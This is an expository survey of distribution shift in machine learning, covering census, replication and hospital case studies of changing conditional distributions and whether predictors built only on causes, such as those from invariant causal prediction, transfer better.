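If SHIFT finds such a group, it then tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the loss. It flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when the data don't rule that set out, so with little data it may flag many sets unrelated to the loss.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a common measure of conditional shift, the average difference between P(Y|x) and P′(Y|x) over the target's inputs, is undefined if some of those inputs never occur in the source. They instead use optimal transport, which matches source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between matched inputs is as small as possible, and they add a small term to make the matching unique. The total distance between matched inputs measures the change in the inputs, and the average difference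 between their label distributions measures the change in the conditional. An earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), calls this second quantity the "total pair" shift. Chen and Xia prove that the target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of each measure.

Their measure of conditional shift can be large even when the conditional is fixed. Suppose a patient's percentage risk of a disease equals their age in both populations, but every source patient is 40 and every target patient is 60. Matching the 40-year-olds with the 60-year-olds gives a difference of 20 percentage points, although risk depends on age in the same way in both populations. The measure is useful for bounding a predictor's error, but a high value does not show that the mechanism has changed.

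### Census and traffic data

In the WhyShift study, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Cai and colleagues' split to five data sets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether they live at the same address as a year ago, and whether they have public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. The reference predictor was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

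The table shows one source-target pair from each of the study's seven settings. The last column is the loss multiplied by the share of it attributed to the conditional.

| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the conditional | Points due to the conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Same address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
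| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0 |

A change in the conditional can account for a large share of a small accuracy loss. Its share is smaller in the accident data than in the move from California to Puerto Rico, but it lowers accuracy by more points.

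Liu and colleagues created the age shift by sampling Californians so that 80% came from the younger group in the source and 80% came from the older group in the target. The sampling depended only on age, which is an input, so the conditional stayed fixed by design. Accuracy still fell by 11.2 points, and the split correctly attributed none of this loss to a change in the conditional.

They also compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, to see whether accuracy in the source predicts accuracy in the target. A straight line through the results explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for the age shift and 75% for the change from 2010 to 2017. It explained only 4% to 51% for the five pairs of places, where the change in the conditional caused most of the loss. Choosing the model that does best on source data is therefore much less reliable when the conditional has changed.

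### How to read the headline figures

Liu and colleagues chose the pairs in the table to represent a wide range of conditional shifts, so the table does not show how common such shifts are. They report that separately, in two places. In the introduction, they attribute the fall in accuracy primarily to the conditional in 80% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In a later section, they describe the 169 pairs in the same way, but report that the conditional caused more than half of the fall in 87.2% of them, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%.

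If "primarily" means more than half, the 80% should have been 87.2%. The number 169 is also doubtful. Neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is a whole number of pairs, but 41 and 33 pairs out of 47 round to these percentages, as do the same multiples of all three numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, 169 is the total number of possible pairs in the seven settings, so the percentages probably describe only the pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. On any of these readings, the change in the conditional caused most of the loss in a large majority of the pairs counted.

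The latest revision, from November 2024, is retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and covers 60,000 model configurations instead of 86,000. Its abstract no longer gives a percentage, but Liu and colleagues still find that conditional shifts are the most common kind "on our testbed". They also report that algorithms designed to be robust to a change of population did no better than ordinary ones.

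The restriction to one testbed matters because the result depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. If changes in the conditional tend to reduce accuracy more than changes in the inputs do, then counting only pairs that lose more than 8 points makes conditional shifts look more common than they are among all pairs. Many pairs also share a source, so they are not independent evidence. If California's labour market is unusual, for example, every pair that starts from California will reflect that.

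Liu and colleagues found a different result when comparing demographic groups in standard benchmarks. They trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and applied it to the smallest, such as non-white women. They then compared its error with the lowest error that a model of the same type could achieve on the smaller group. The gap was small, which they take as a sign that the conditional largely carries over between these groups. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they measured only whether answers were right or wrong. If 60% of people with some input have the label "yes" in one group and 90% do in the other, the best answer is "yes" for both, so a model trained on the first group would be as accurate for these people in the second group as one trained there, even though its probabilities would be badly wrong.

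### Why the conditional changes between places

Liu and colleagues conjecture that conditional shifts are common in tables of this kind because important inputs are missing, as hard water was in the boiler example. Economic and political conditions affect incomes and differ between places, but they do not appear in the census records. Liu and colleagues found that the conditional differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education.

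For public insurance, the missing input may be a state law. Louisiana extended Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults in 2016, and Nebraska did so in 2020. Between those years, a person with the same income and family could qualify in Louisiana but not in Nebraska. This is a real version of the earlier example in which states set different income limits for the same benefit.

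Liu and colleagues did not sort their tasks by causal direction, but most look more causal than anticausal. Schooling and occupation affect income, and income affects eligibility for insurance. Some inputs are less clear. Marriage, for instance, may be partly an effect of income. The results still count against a general expectation that the conditional stays fixed when most inputs are causes. They do not refute the strict argument for causal prediction, which assumes that only the inputs change, but they show that this assumption is often false for pairs of states and cities.

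Liu and colleagues expect conditional shifts to be less common in images and text. They reason that the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label, and that people assign the label by looking at the input. They did not test this, since all five of their data sets are tables. The reasoning applies to annotators' labels, if annotators label the same way everywhere, but not to labels such as biopsy results.

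Even when the full image determines the label, the features a network extracts from it may not. Cai and colleagues trained two networks to recognise land use in satellite images taken before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 or later. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with a popular method for handling covariate shift, which pushes the network to extract features that look the same in both periods. They applied the split to each network's features instead of the raw images. For the ordinary network, the largest part of the loss came from a change in the features. For the other network, that part was smaller, but the loss from a change in the label given the features was much larger, and accuracy on the later images was no better.

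### All pairs of US states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used the same three census tasks with every ordered pair of 51 places in the US, which gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. Because they used every pair, they could not have picked pairs to favor a conclusion. They applied Cai and colleagues' split and concluded that the shifts between places are mainly changes in the conditional.

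The study's supporting graph shows, for each task, the 500 pairs of states with the largest losses from shifts in the conditional. These shifts would look important in such a selection even if they mattered little in most of the other 2,050 pairs. So the study gives good evidence that large conditional shifts occur in many pairs, but weaker evidence about a typical pair.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much a few labels from the target help. They turned each census record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled records from the target. In the public insurance task, the extra training raised the macro F1 score by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shifts.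 Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the two labels.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues took a larger gain from a few labelled examples in their language studies as a sign of a stable mechanism. In the census data, the gain was larger where the conditional had changed more, which supports taking a larger gain as a sign of a changed mechanism instead.

If missing inputs cause the conditional to change, supplying them should help. Zeng and colleagues tried this by adding text about each state's economy from Wikipedia, or background information that GPT-4 wrote for each task. When they used labelled target records only to choose the network's settings, the extra text improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of who had moved house. When they also trained the network further on 32 such records, the text improved predictions of public insurance, by an average of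 1.4 points for the Wikipedia version. A general description of an economy may not contain the facts that matter for a given task, such as the state's income limit for Medicaid.

### Replicated experiments

Psychologists often repeat an experiment elsewhere and get a different result. In one large project, 39 of 100 replications succeeded. Researchers often suggest that the participants differed, for example that the second study had more women or older people. If that is the whole explanation, the effect for a given kind of person is the same in both studies, and reweighting one study's participants to resemble the other's should remove the discrepancy. This explanation assumes that the conditional distribution of the outcome, given the treatment and the participants' characteristics, stays fixed.

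Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested this explanation by splitting the discrepancy between an original study and its replication into parts. They first reweighted the replication's participants to match the original's on characteristics such as age and sex, then also matched intermediate variables that the treatment can affect. The remaining discrepancy, or residual, could come from unrecorded characteristics or small differences in experimental procedure.

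Suppose a treatment raised scores by 10 points in the original study and by 4 in the replication. If matching the participants raises the replication's estimate to 5 points, and then also matching the intermediate variable raises it to 6, each explains 1 point of the 6-point discrepancy and 4 points remain. Chance also contributes to the discrepancy, but without publication bias it is as likely to have widened the gap as narrowed it. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler therefore estimate its contribution as zero and express the uncertainty with confidence intervals. They correct separately for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results.

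In the behavioural experiments, participants' recorded characteristics and the intermediate variables often explained very little. Sometimes the data were too noisy to tell, and in other cases there was strong evidence that something unrecorded mattered. The method cannot include a characteristic whose values do not overlap between the two studies, such as country when they took place in different countries, so a difference between countries would end up in the residual.

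These experiments should satisfy the fixed-conditional assumption better than most data. The researchers assigned the treatment at random, so no hidden cause influences both treatment and outcome, and the replications aimed to follow the original procedure. Yet the distribution of the outcome given the treatment and the recorded characteristics still often differed.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied the same problem on a larger scale, using 680 studies from projects that repeated the same experiments across 65 sites. When they assumed a fixed conditional and adjusted for participants' characteristics, their intervals for the result at a new site contained the actual result less often than they should have.

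Their main finding is that the size of the input shift can still indicate how large the conditional shift might be. After they standardised both shifts, the input shift was usually at least as large as the conditional one. An analyst who has only the participants' characteristics from a new site can therefore measure how unusual those participants are and widen the interval for the result to match. The pattern does not appear without standardisation, because raw shifts in age and in a test score are in different units and vary by different amounts.

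A model of random shifts might explain such a pattern. If the source population is divided into many small cells, and each cell becomes a little more or less common in the target at random, the average of any quantity will change, typically in proportion to its standard deviation. This applies both to participants' characteristics and to the part of the outcome that the characteristics do not predict. If the average characteristics at a new site typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations, and the unpredicted part of the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average outcome for people with given characteristics is likely to differ by about 2 points, in an unpredictable direction.

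### The independence premise

If this pattern is general, one version of the independence of mechanism and input is false for these data, namely the claim that a change in the inputs is not evidence that the mechanism has changed. The earlier argument for causal prediction relied on that claim. In the random-shift model, a large change in the inputs suggests that the two sites differ a lot overall, so it is also a reason to expect a large change in the conditional.

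Inputs and the conditional can change together without either change causing the other. Suppose, for example, that half of all pairs of sites are similar and half are dissimilar.

| | Similar sites | Dissimilar sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ | 20% | 80% |
| Conditional differs | 10% | 60% |

This example assumes that, among pairs of similar sites and among pairs of dissimilar sites, whether the inputs differ is independent of whether the conditional differs. The conditional differs in 35% of all pairs. If the inputs differ, there is an 80% chance that the sites are dissimilar, and the chance that the conditional differs rises to 50%. If the inputs do not differ, the chance that the conditional differs falls to 20%.

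The claim that changing the inputs does not change the mechanism can still be true here. If one site recruited older participants, the response at each age might stay the same. These data also don't contradict the postulate that P(X) and P(Y|X) share no information within a single population. But a prediction about two populations that differ in many ways at once does not follow from these claims. If populations were independent draws from the model in the causal de Finetti theorem, how much their inputs differ could not help predict how much their mechanisms differ.

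The replication data do not settle whether the input shift can be used to bound the conditional shift. The finding that the conditional shift is usually smaller does not show that the two are correlated, since it would also appear if every conditional shift were small and every input shift large. The studies are also psychology experiments in which each site tried to follow the same instructions. A hospital that replaces its monitors can change P(Y|X) considerably while admitting the same kinds of patients. An analyst who used the shift in the patients' characteristics to bound the change in P(Y|X) would then expect almost no change.

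## Hospital data in which patients, disease rates and records change together

A hospital may replace its scanners, revise its treatments and start admitting different patients, all in the same year. If a predictor then gets worse, two measures of performance help narrow down the cause.

The first is the AUC, also called the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The second is calibration, or how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates.

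Label shift spoils calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on how the inputs are distributed within each outcome group. Under covariate shift, a model that has learned P(Y|X) correctly stays calibrated, but its AUC can fall if the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new patients. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the median in new patients to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from those patients being more alike.

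### Riskier patients and fewer deaths

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The EuroSCORE formula stayed the same, so its average prediction must have risen because the inputs changed. Patients were older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. At the start, the death rate was 73% of the predicted rate. If that ratio had held, the death rate at the end of the period would have been about 5.6%, but the actual rate was half that. So P(X) moved towards higher risk, P(Y) fell, and the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics, P(Y | X), roughly halved. This estimate assumes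 that EuroSCORE's original error was proportionally the same for low-risk and high-risk patients. If it already overestimated high risks by a larger proportion, P(Y | X) changed less.

The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Knowing the causal direction would not have predicted this failure. Age and heart attacks are causes of death after surgery, so the rule for causal prediction implies that the conditional should have stayed fixed. The researchers who analysed the operations suggested a likely explanation, which is that better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients. If so, the inputs changed because the mechanism had improved, which conflicts with the idea that inputs and mechanisms change separately.

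Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in US veterans' hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, they built seven models from 2003 admissions to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on each of the next nine years. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but all seven models overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues add that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer.

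Davis and colleagues linked the overestimates to the falling rate of injury. They also found that the relation between individual inputs and kidney injury had changed, and that the models' calibration diverged when it did. It may seem that the first finding concerns P(Y) and only the second concerns P(Y|X), but both probably concern P(Y|X). A logistic regression has the form

log-odds of injury = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

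All seven models overestimated risk, which suggests that the constant a had fallen, meaning that patients with the same inputs were at lower risk. If injuries had become rarer only because patients had safer values of x, an accurate model would have lowered its predictions to match. The changed relations between inputs and injury are changes in the b's. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

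A change in patients alone can also spoil the calibration of a model that fits poorly, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Poor calibration in a new population therefore does not prove that the conditional has changed. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared methods for predicting death within 30 days of admission and found that random forests, neural networks and one penalised form of regression were less susceptible to this kind of calibration drift than the other regressions.

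### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

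If the hospitals differed only in prevalence, moving a model from Mount Sinai to the NIH would mean dividing its odds of pneumonia by about 43, by the odds formula. An image with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a 2% chance at the NIH. But the Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. Label shift can't change the AUC, so P(X|Y) must have differed too.

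Zech and colleagues give two reasons for the gap in prevalence, and both would also affect P(X|Y). First, most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. Second, Mount Sinai's labels followed a looser standard than those at the other two sites. A program counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from different definitions of pneumonia.

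Pooling data from two hospitals made the results look much better than they were. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The pooled figure is higher because it includes comparisons between an ill patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH, and a model can get most of those right by recognising the hospital. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

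A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most other regions of an image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall prevalence of 5%. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

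| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue whenever it was informative, and that the apparent gain did not carry over to Indiana. There is weaker evidence that using this clue made predictions in Indiana worse. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the lowest figure, 0.641, is 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the balanced set's interval of 0.645 to 0.819.

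If we regard pneumonia as the cause of the image, we can correctly predict that the label-given-image distribution will change with prevalence. To predict that a model would use the hospital as a clue, an analyst would also have needed to know that the hospital, D, has arrows into both the disease and the image. An analyst who classified the task as causal, because the labels came from radiologists' reports on the images, would have wrongly expected the label-given-image distribution to stay fixed.

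### When the input records a doctor's suspicion

The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients with portable X-rays from the inpatient wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could identify which department an X-ray came from every time. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the machines only when they later looked through the images.

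Doctors also choose tests according to what they suspect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on the type of scanner and the priority of the order, among other things, it fell to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. An urgent order often means that a doctor already suspects a fracture, and urgent patients may go to a particular scanner. The image then carries traces of the doctor's opinion:

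fracture → symptoms → doctor's suspicion → choice of scanner → image

If a hospital starts sending every patient to the same scanner, the choice of scanner no longer helps predict fractures, and P(fracture | image) changes even though fractures look the same as before. Because the fracture causes the image, an analyst can expect a change in P(image | fracture) to alter P(fracture | image). But the analyst would have to know how the hospital schedules its scans to recognize that a new schedule changes P(image | fracture).

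Butler and colleagues give a similar example from dermatology. Doctors mark the skin around lesions that worry them, and the marks appear in the photographs. A model can learn that marked lesions are often malignant, then fail at a clinic where doctors mark every lesion or none.

The reason a patient was tested can matter even when the model's inputs don't reflect it. *Against reflexive recalibration* cites a model that predicted whether a prostate cancer was slow-growing and harmless. Its developers used data from patients who had come to a clinic, usually because something was wrong. Among men whose cancer was found by screening, harmless cancers were more common than the model predicted.

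### A change of record system

MIMIC-III is a widely used database of intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045. The public version of the database hides the dates of care, so most researchers trained and tested their models on a mixture of years.

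In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the years for 21,877 patients and used data from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die there. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They did this once with 181 raw codes and once with the codes grouped by hand into 68 clinical categories, so that both codes for heart rate counted as the same input. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year to any later one.

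| Model | Raw codes | Clinical categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a neural network designed for missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The two columns describe the same patients and deaths, so the difference comes from how the data were coded. For the random forest, grouping the codes removed about four fifths of the loss. The remaining 0.06 could come from changes in patients, treatment or disease rates, or from chance, because Nestor and colleagues did not measure changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) separately.

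With raw codes, the inputs before and after the switch hardly overlap. Each code also had a marker for whether it was measured in a given hour. Before 2008, a missing heart rate might have reflected something about a patient's care, but after the switch the old heart-rate code, 211, was missing for everyone. Reweighting the old records could not have helped, because they contained no patients with inputs like those in the new ones.

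Shuffling the data across years had hidden much of the problem. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 on future years. With clinical categories, it had an AUC of 0.86 on shuffled data and averaged 0.85 on future years.

The change was in how the patient's heart rate was recorded as an input, so it makes no difference here whether heart rate causes death or only reflects an illness that does. An analyst could have predicted the failure from knowing that the hospital had bought new software.

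### Changes in treatment and in the meaning of the outcome

A new definition can change P(Y|X) in a single day without changing anyone's health. Butler and colleagues mention sepsis, whose official criteria changed in 2016 from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. They also mention COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code in the standard international list until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of the seven-year risk of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions that overestimated the rates in an Australian study because the study defined cardiovascular disease differently. In a causal graph, such a change is an arrow from D directly into the label.

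Some outcomes, such as hospital admission, depend on whether people seek care. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), the share of all patients whom the score correctly flagged as high-risk fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. If the score flagged exactly a tenth of patients each year, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from 18% to 14%.

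Parikh, a doctor involved in the work, told HMP Global Learning Network that the biggest changes were fewer in-person visits, more remote appointments and fewer hospital admissions, all of which reflect the COVID-19 pandemic. Clinicians also ordered fewer laboratory tests. Fewer tests change P(X), and fewer admissions change P(Y). If equally ill people became less likely to go to hospital, P(Y|X) changed too. The fall in correct flags doesn't show how much each change contributed. Because illness leads to admission, the causal direction would again have suggested that P(Y|X) was stable.

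Treatment policy matters most when the treatment is an input. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. One clinic prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, so patients who take it there are at high risk. At a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs, the same model would overestimate the risk for patients who take it. In this example, the drug use, the marker level and the dementia all result from the same damage to the brain, and none causes another, so the task is neither causal nor anticausal.

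Using a predictor can also change the conditional distribution it was trained to predict. Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. The observed rate is then 20%, and the model looks badly calibrated because doctors acted on its predictions. If the hospital retrains the model on these patients without recording the treatment, the new model will give similar patients a 20% risk, and doctors may stop treating them. Van Calster and colleagues describe this as a particularly difficult problem, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

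### Sorting the cases

Butler and colleagues propose three categories of shift, according to where it comes from:

- Population: who the patients are, how ill they are and how they reach the hospital.
- Exposure, selection and observation: how hospitals admit, treat and measure patients.
- Definition: what a diagnosis or a code means.

| Case | What differed between source and target | Category |
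|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Patients' risk factors; quality of care | Population; exposure |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Disease rates; equipment; labelling rules | All three |
| Intensive-care records | Codes for the same measurements | Observation |
| Australian heart study | Definition of the outcome | Definition |
| Veterans' risk score | Visits, tests and admissions | Population; exposure and observation |

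The categories, which Butler and colleagues say can overlap, are a useful checklist but don't determine the remedy. Better surgery and new record codes both belong to the second category, but an analyst can translate the codes, while better surgery requires new estimates of risk. The causal graph is more informative because it shows which variables the change affects.

A graph helps only if it contains the right arrows. For the dementia model, Butler and colleagues recommend dropping donepezil and predicting from the blood marker alone. This works in their graph because the only arrow from D goes into the prescription. But they imagine a model developed on research volunteers and used in ordinary clinics, where patients may well have more advanced disease. If so, the graph also needs an arrow from D into the damage to the brain, and the risk for a given marker result changes too.

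Another of their hypothetical cases, an example of Berkson's paradox, has a more serious gap. A specialist hospital admits people mainly for two unrelated conditions, severe heart failure and severe asthma, so among its patients asthma seems to protect against heart failure. Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each patient by 1/P(admitted | asthma, heart failure), which recovers the relation in the general population. They say the result will still hold at a community hospital with a looser admission policy.

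But the community hospital also selects its patients. Suppose 10% of people have severe heart failure, and both hospitals admit everyone who has either disease. The specialist hospital also admits 5% of people with neither, and the community hospital admits 20% of them. Among patients without asthma, 69% have heart failure at the specialist hospital and 36% at the community hospital. The reweighted model would predict 10%. The correct weight is each patient's probability of admission to the community hospital divided by their probability of admission to the specialist one.

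Butler and colleagues' three worked cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often each category causes problems in practice. *Validation is not enough* (2026) offers some evidence from clinical AI systems. Their calibration got worse before their AUC did, and the decline was associated with more missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available. It was less strongly and less consistently associated with changes in patients' demographics and in how often the outcome occurred. Davis and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong association with the frequency of the outcome. The two results are compatible, since the systems and periods differ. Both are associations, and missing data can also increase because the patients have changed, for example when people with milder illness stop coming in for tests.

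Figures for a whole population may understate how common these changes are. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* looked for changes between 2015 and 2020 in 1,010 prediction tasks covering 242 health outcomes. It found a change in the whole population for 9.7% of the tasks, and in at least one group of patients for 93.0%. The 93.0% does not mean that predictions got worse for most patients, since one affected group was enough for a task to be included.

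## Whether predictors built only on causes transfer better

If some inputs make the conditional change between populations, one remedy is to collect data from several source populations and keep only a set of inputs for which P(Y|X) is the same in all of them. In the lung cancer example, the predictor would use smoking and ignore weight loss, because wider screening changed how weight loss relates to cancer. The label's causes are the obvious inputs to keep, because the conditional given those causes is fixed if they are all recorded and the label's mechanism is the same everywhere.

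### Searching for stable inputs

In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published an algorithm based on this idea, invariant causal prediction. It has three steps:

1. Take a subset of the inputs and test whether the conditional given that subset is the same in every source population.
2. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep those that pass.
3. Return the inputs that appear in all the subsets that passed.

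The last step protects against false claims about causes. Under the conditions above, the label's distribution given its full set of causes stays fixed, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts that set at least 95% of the time. When it does, every input common to all accepted subsets is a cause, though some causes may be missing.

In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) aimed to predict well rather than to identify causes. They used a similar search but chose the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out source data. The table compares the two methods for the graph smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, assuming enough data to avoid testing errors.

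| What differs between the source populations | Subsets that pass | Inputs in all of them | Passing subset with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four, including the empty one | None | Smoking and weight loss |
| How many people smoke | Smoking; smoking and weight loss | Smoking | Smoking and weight loss |
| How cancer affects weight | The empty one; smoking | None | Smoking |
| Both | Smoking | Smoking | Smoking |

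When the populations are identical, invariant causal prediction returns no inputs, because it has no evidence about which ones are causes. That is reasonable for a method that looks for causes, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that it leads to very bad predictions. Their own method has the opposite weakness, because it can exclude an input only if that input's behaviour already varies among the sources. In the second row it keeps weight loss, which looks stable in the source data, so the predictor will be wrong if the target then changes its screening policy.

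The method tests a subset by regressing the label on it and checking whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every population. Unstable subsets can pass this test when samples are small. Searching every subset also becomes impractical with many inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, which took about 1.6 seconds to search, but 30 inputs have over a billion. For larger problems, the method adds or removes one input at a time, which is fast but isn't guaranteed to find a stable subset.

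### The worst-case guarantee

Write X_S for the chosen inputs and X_N for the rest. Suppose that P(Y|X_S) is the same in the target as in the sources. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that source data cannot test it. They consider the predictor that returns the average label given the chosen inputs:

f_S(x) = E(Y | X_S = x_S)

They prove that no other continuous predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over all targets that satisfy the assumption (and a technical condition on densities).

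The proof compares f_S with another predictor f that may use all the inputs. For any allowed target, we can construct a second in which X_S and Y have the same joint distribution as before, but X_N is independent of both, as if its values had been shuffled across examples. P(Y|X_S) has not changed, so the second target is also allowed. X_N carries no information about Y in the second target, so f cannot do better than f_S there. Since f_S ignores X_N, its error is the same in both targets. So for every allowed target, there is another in which the error of f is at least as large as the error of f_S in the first. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least as large as that of f_S.

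The guarantee depends on allowing a very wide range of targets, including ones where lung cancer is no longer connected with weight loss. If real targets never differ that much from the sources, a predictor that uses weight loss could be better in all of them.

### Stability and accuracy

A predictor based on a fixed conditional can be less accurate in a new population than one based on a conditional that changes. Suppose that half of all cases have the label "yes". A recorded cause matches the label 60% of the time in every population. A recorded effect matches it 90% of the time in the source and 80% in the target. Only the conditional given the cause is fixed, but a predictor that uses the effect is right 80% of the time in the target, compared with 60% for one that uses the cause.

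The comparison also depends on the measure of error. In the table, one predictor assigns 90% probability to the label that the effect indicates, and the other assigns 60% to the label that the cause indicates.

| Population | Accuracy, effect | Accuracy, cause | Squared error, effect | Squared error, cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Target with a small shift | 80% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
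| Target with a larger shift | 70% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Target where the effect is unrelated to the label | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With the larger shift, the predictor that uses the effect is still right more often than the one that uses the cause, but its probabilities are now too confident and its squared error is slightly higher. The predictor that uses the cause is right more often only when the effect matches the label less than 60% of the time.

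"Transfers better" can therefore mean either losing less accuracy in a new target or being more accurate there. The cause-based predictor transfers better in the first sense, since it loses no accuracy in any of these targets and the effect-based predictor always loses some. But someone choosing between them for a particular target should care about which is more accurate there.

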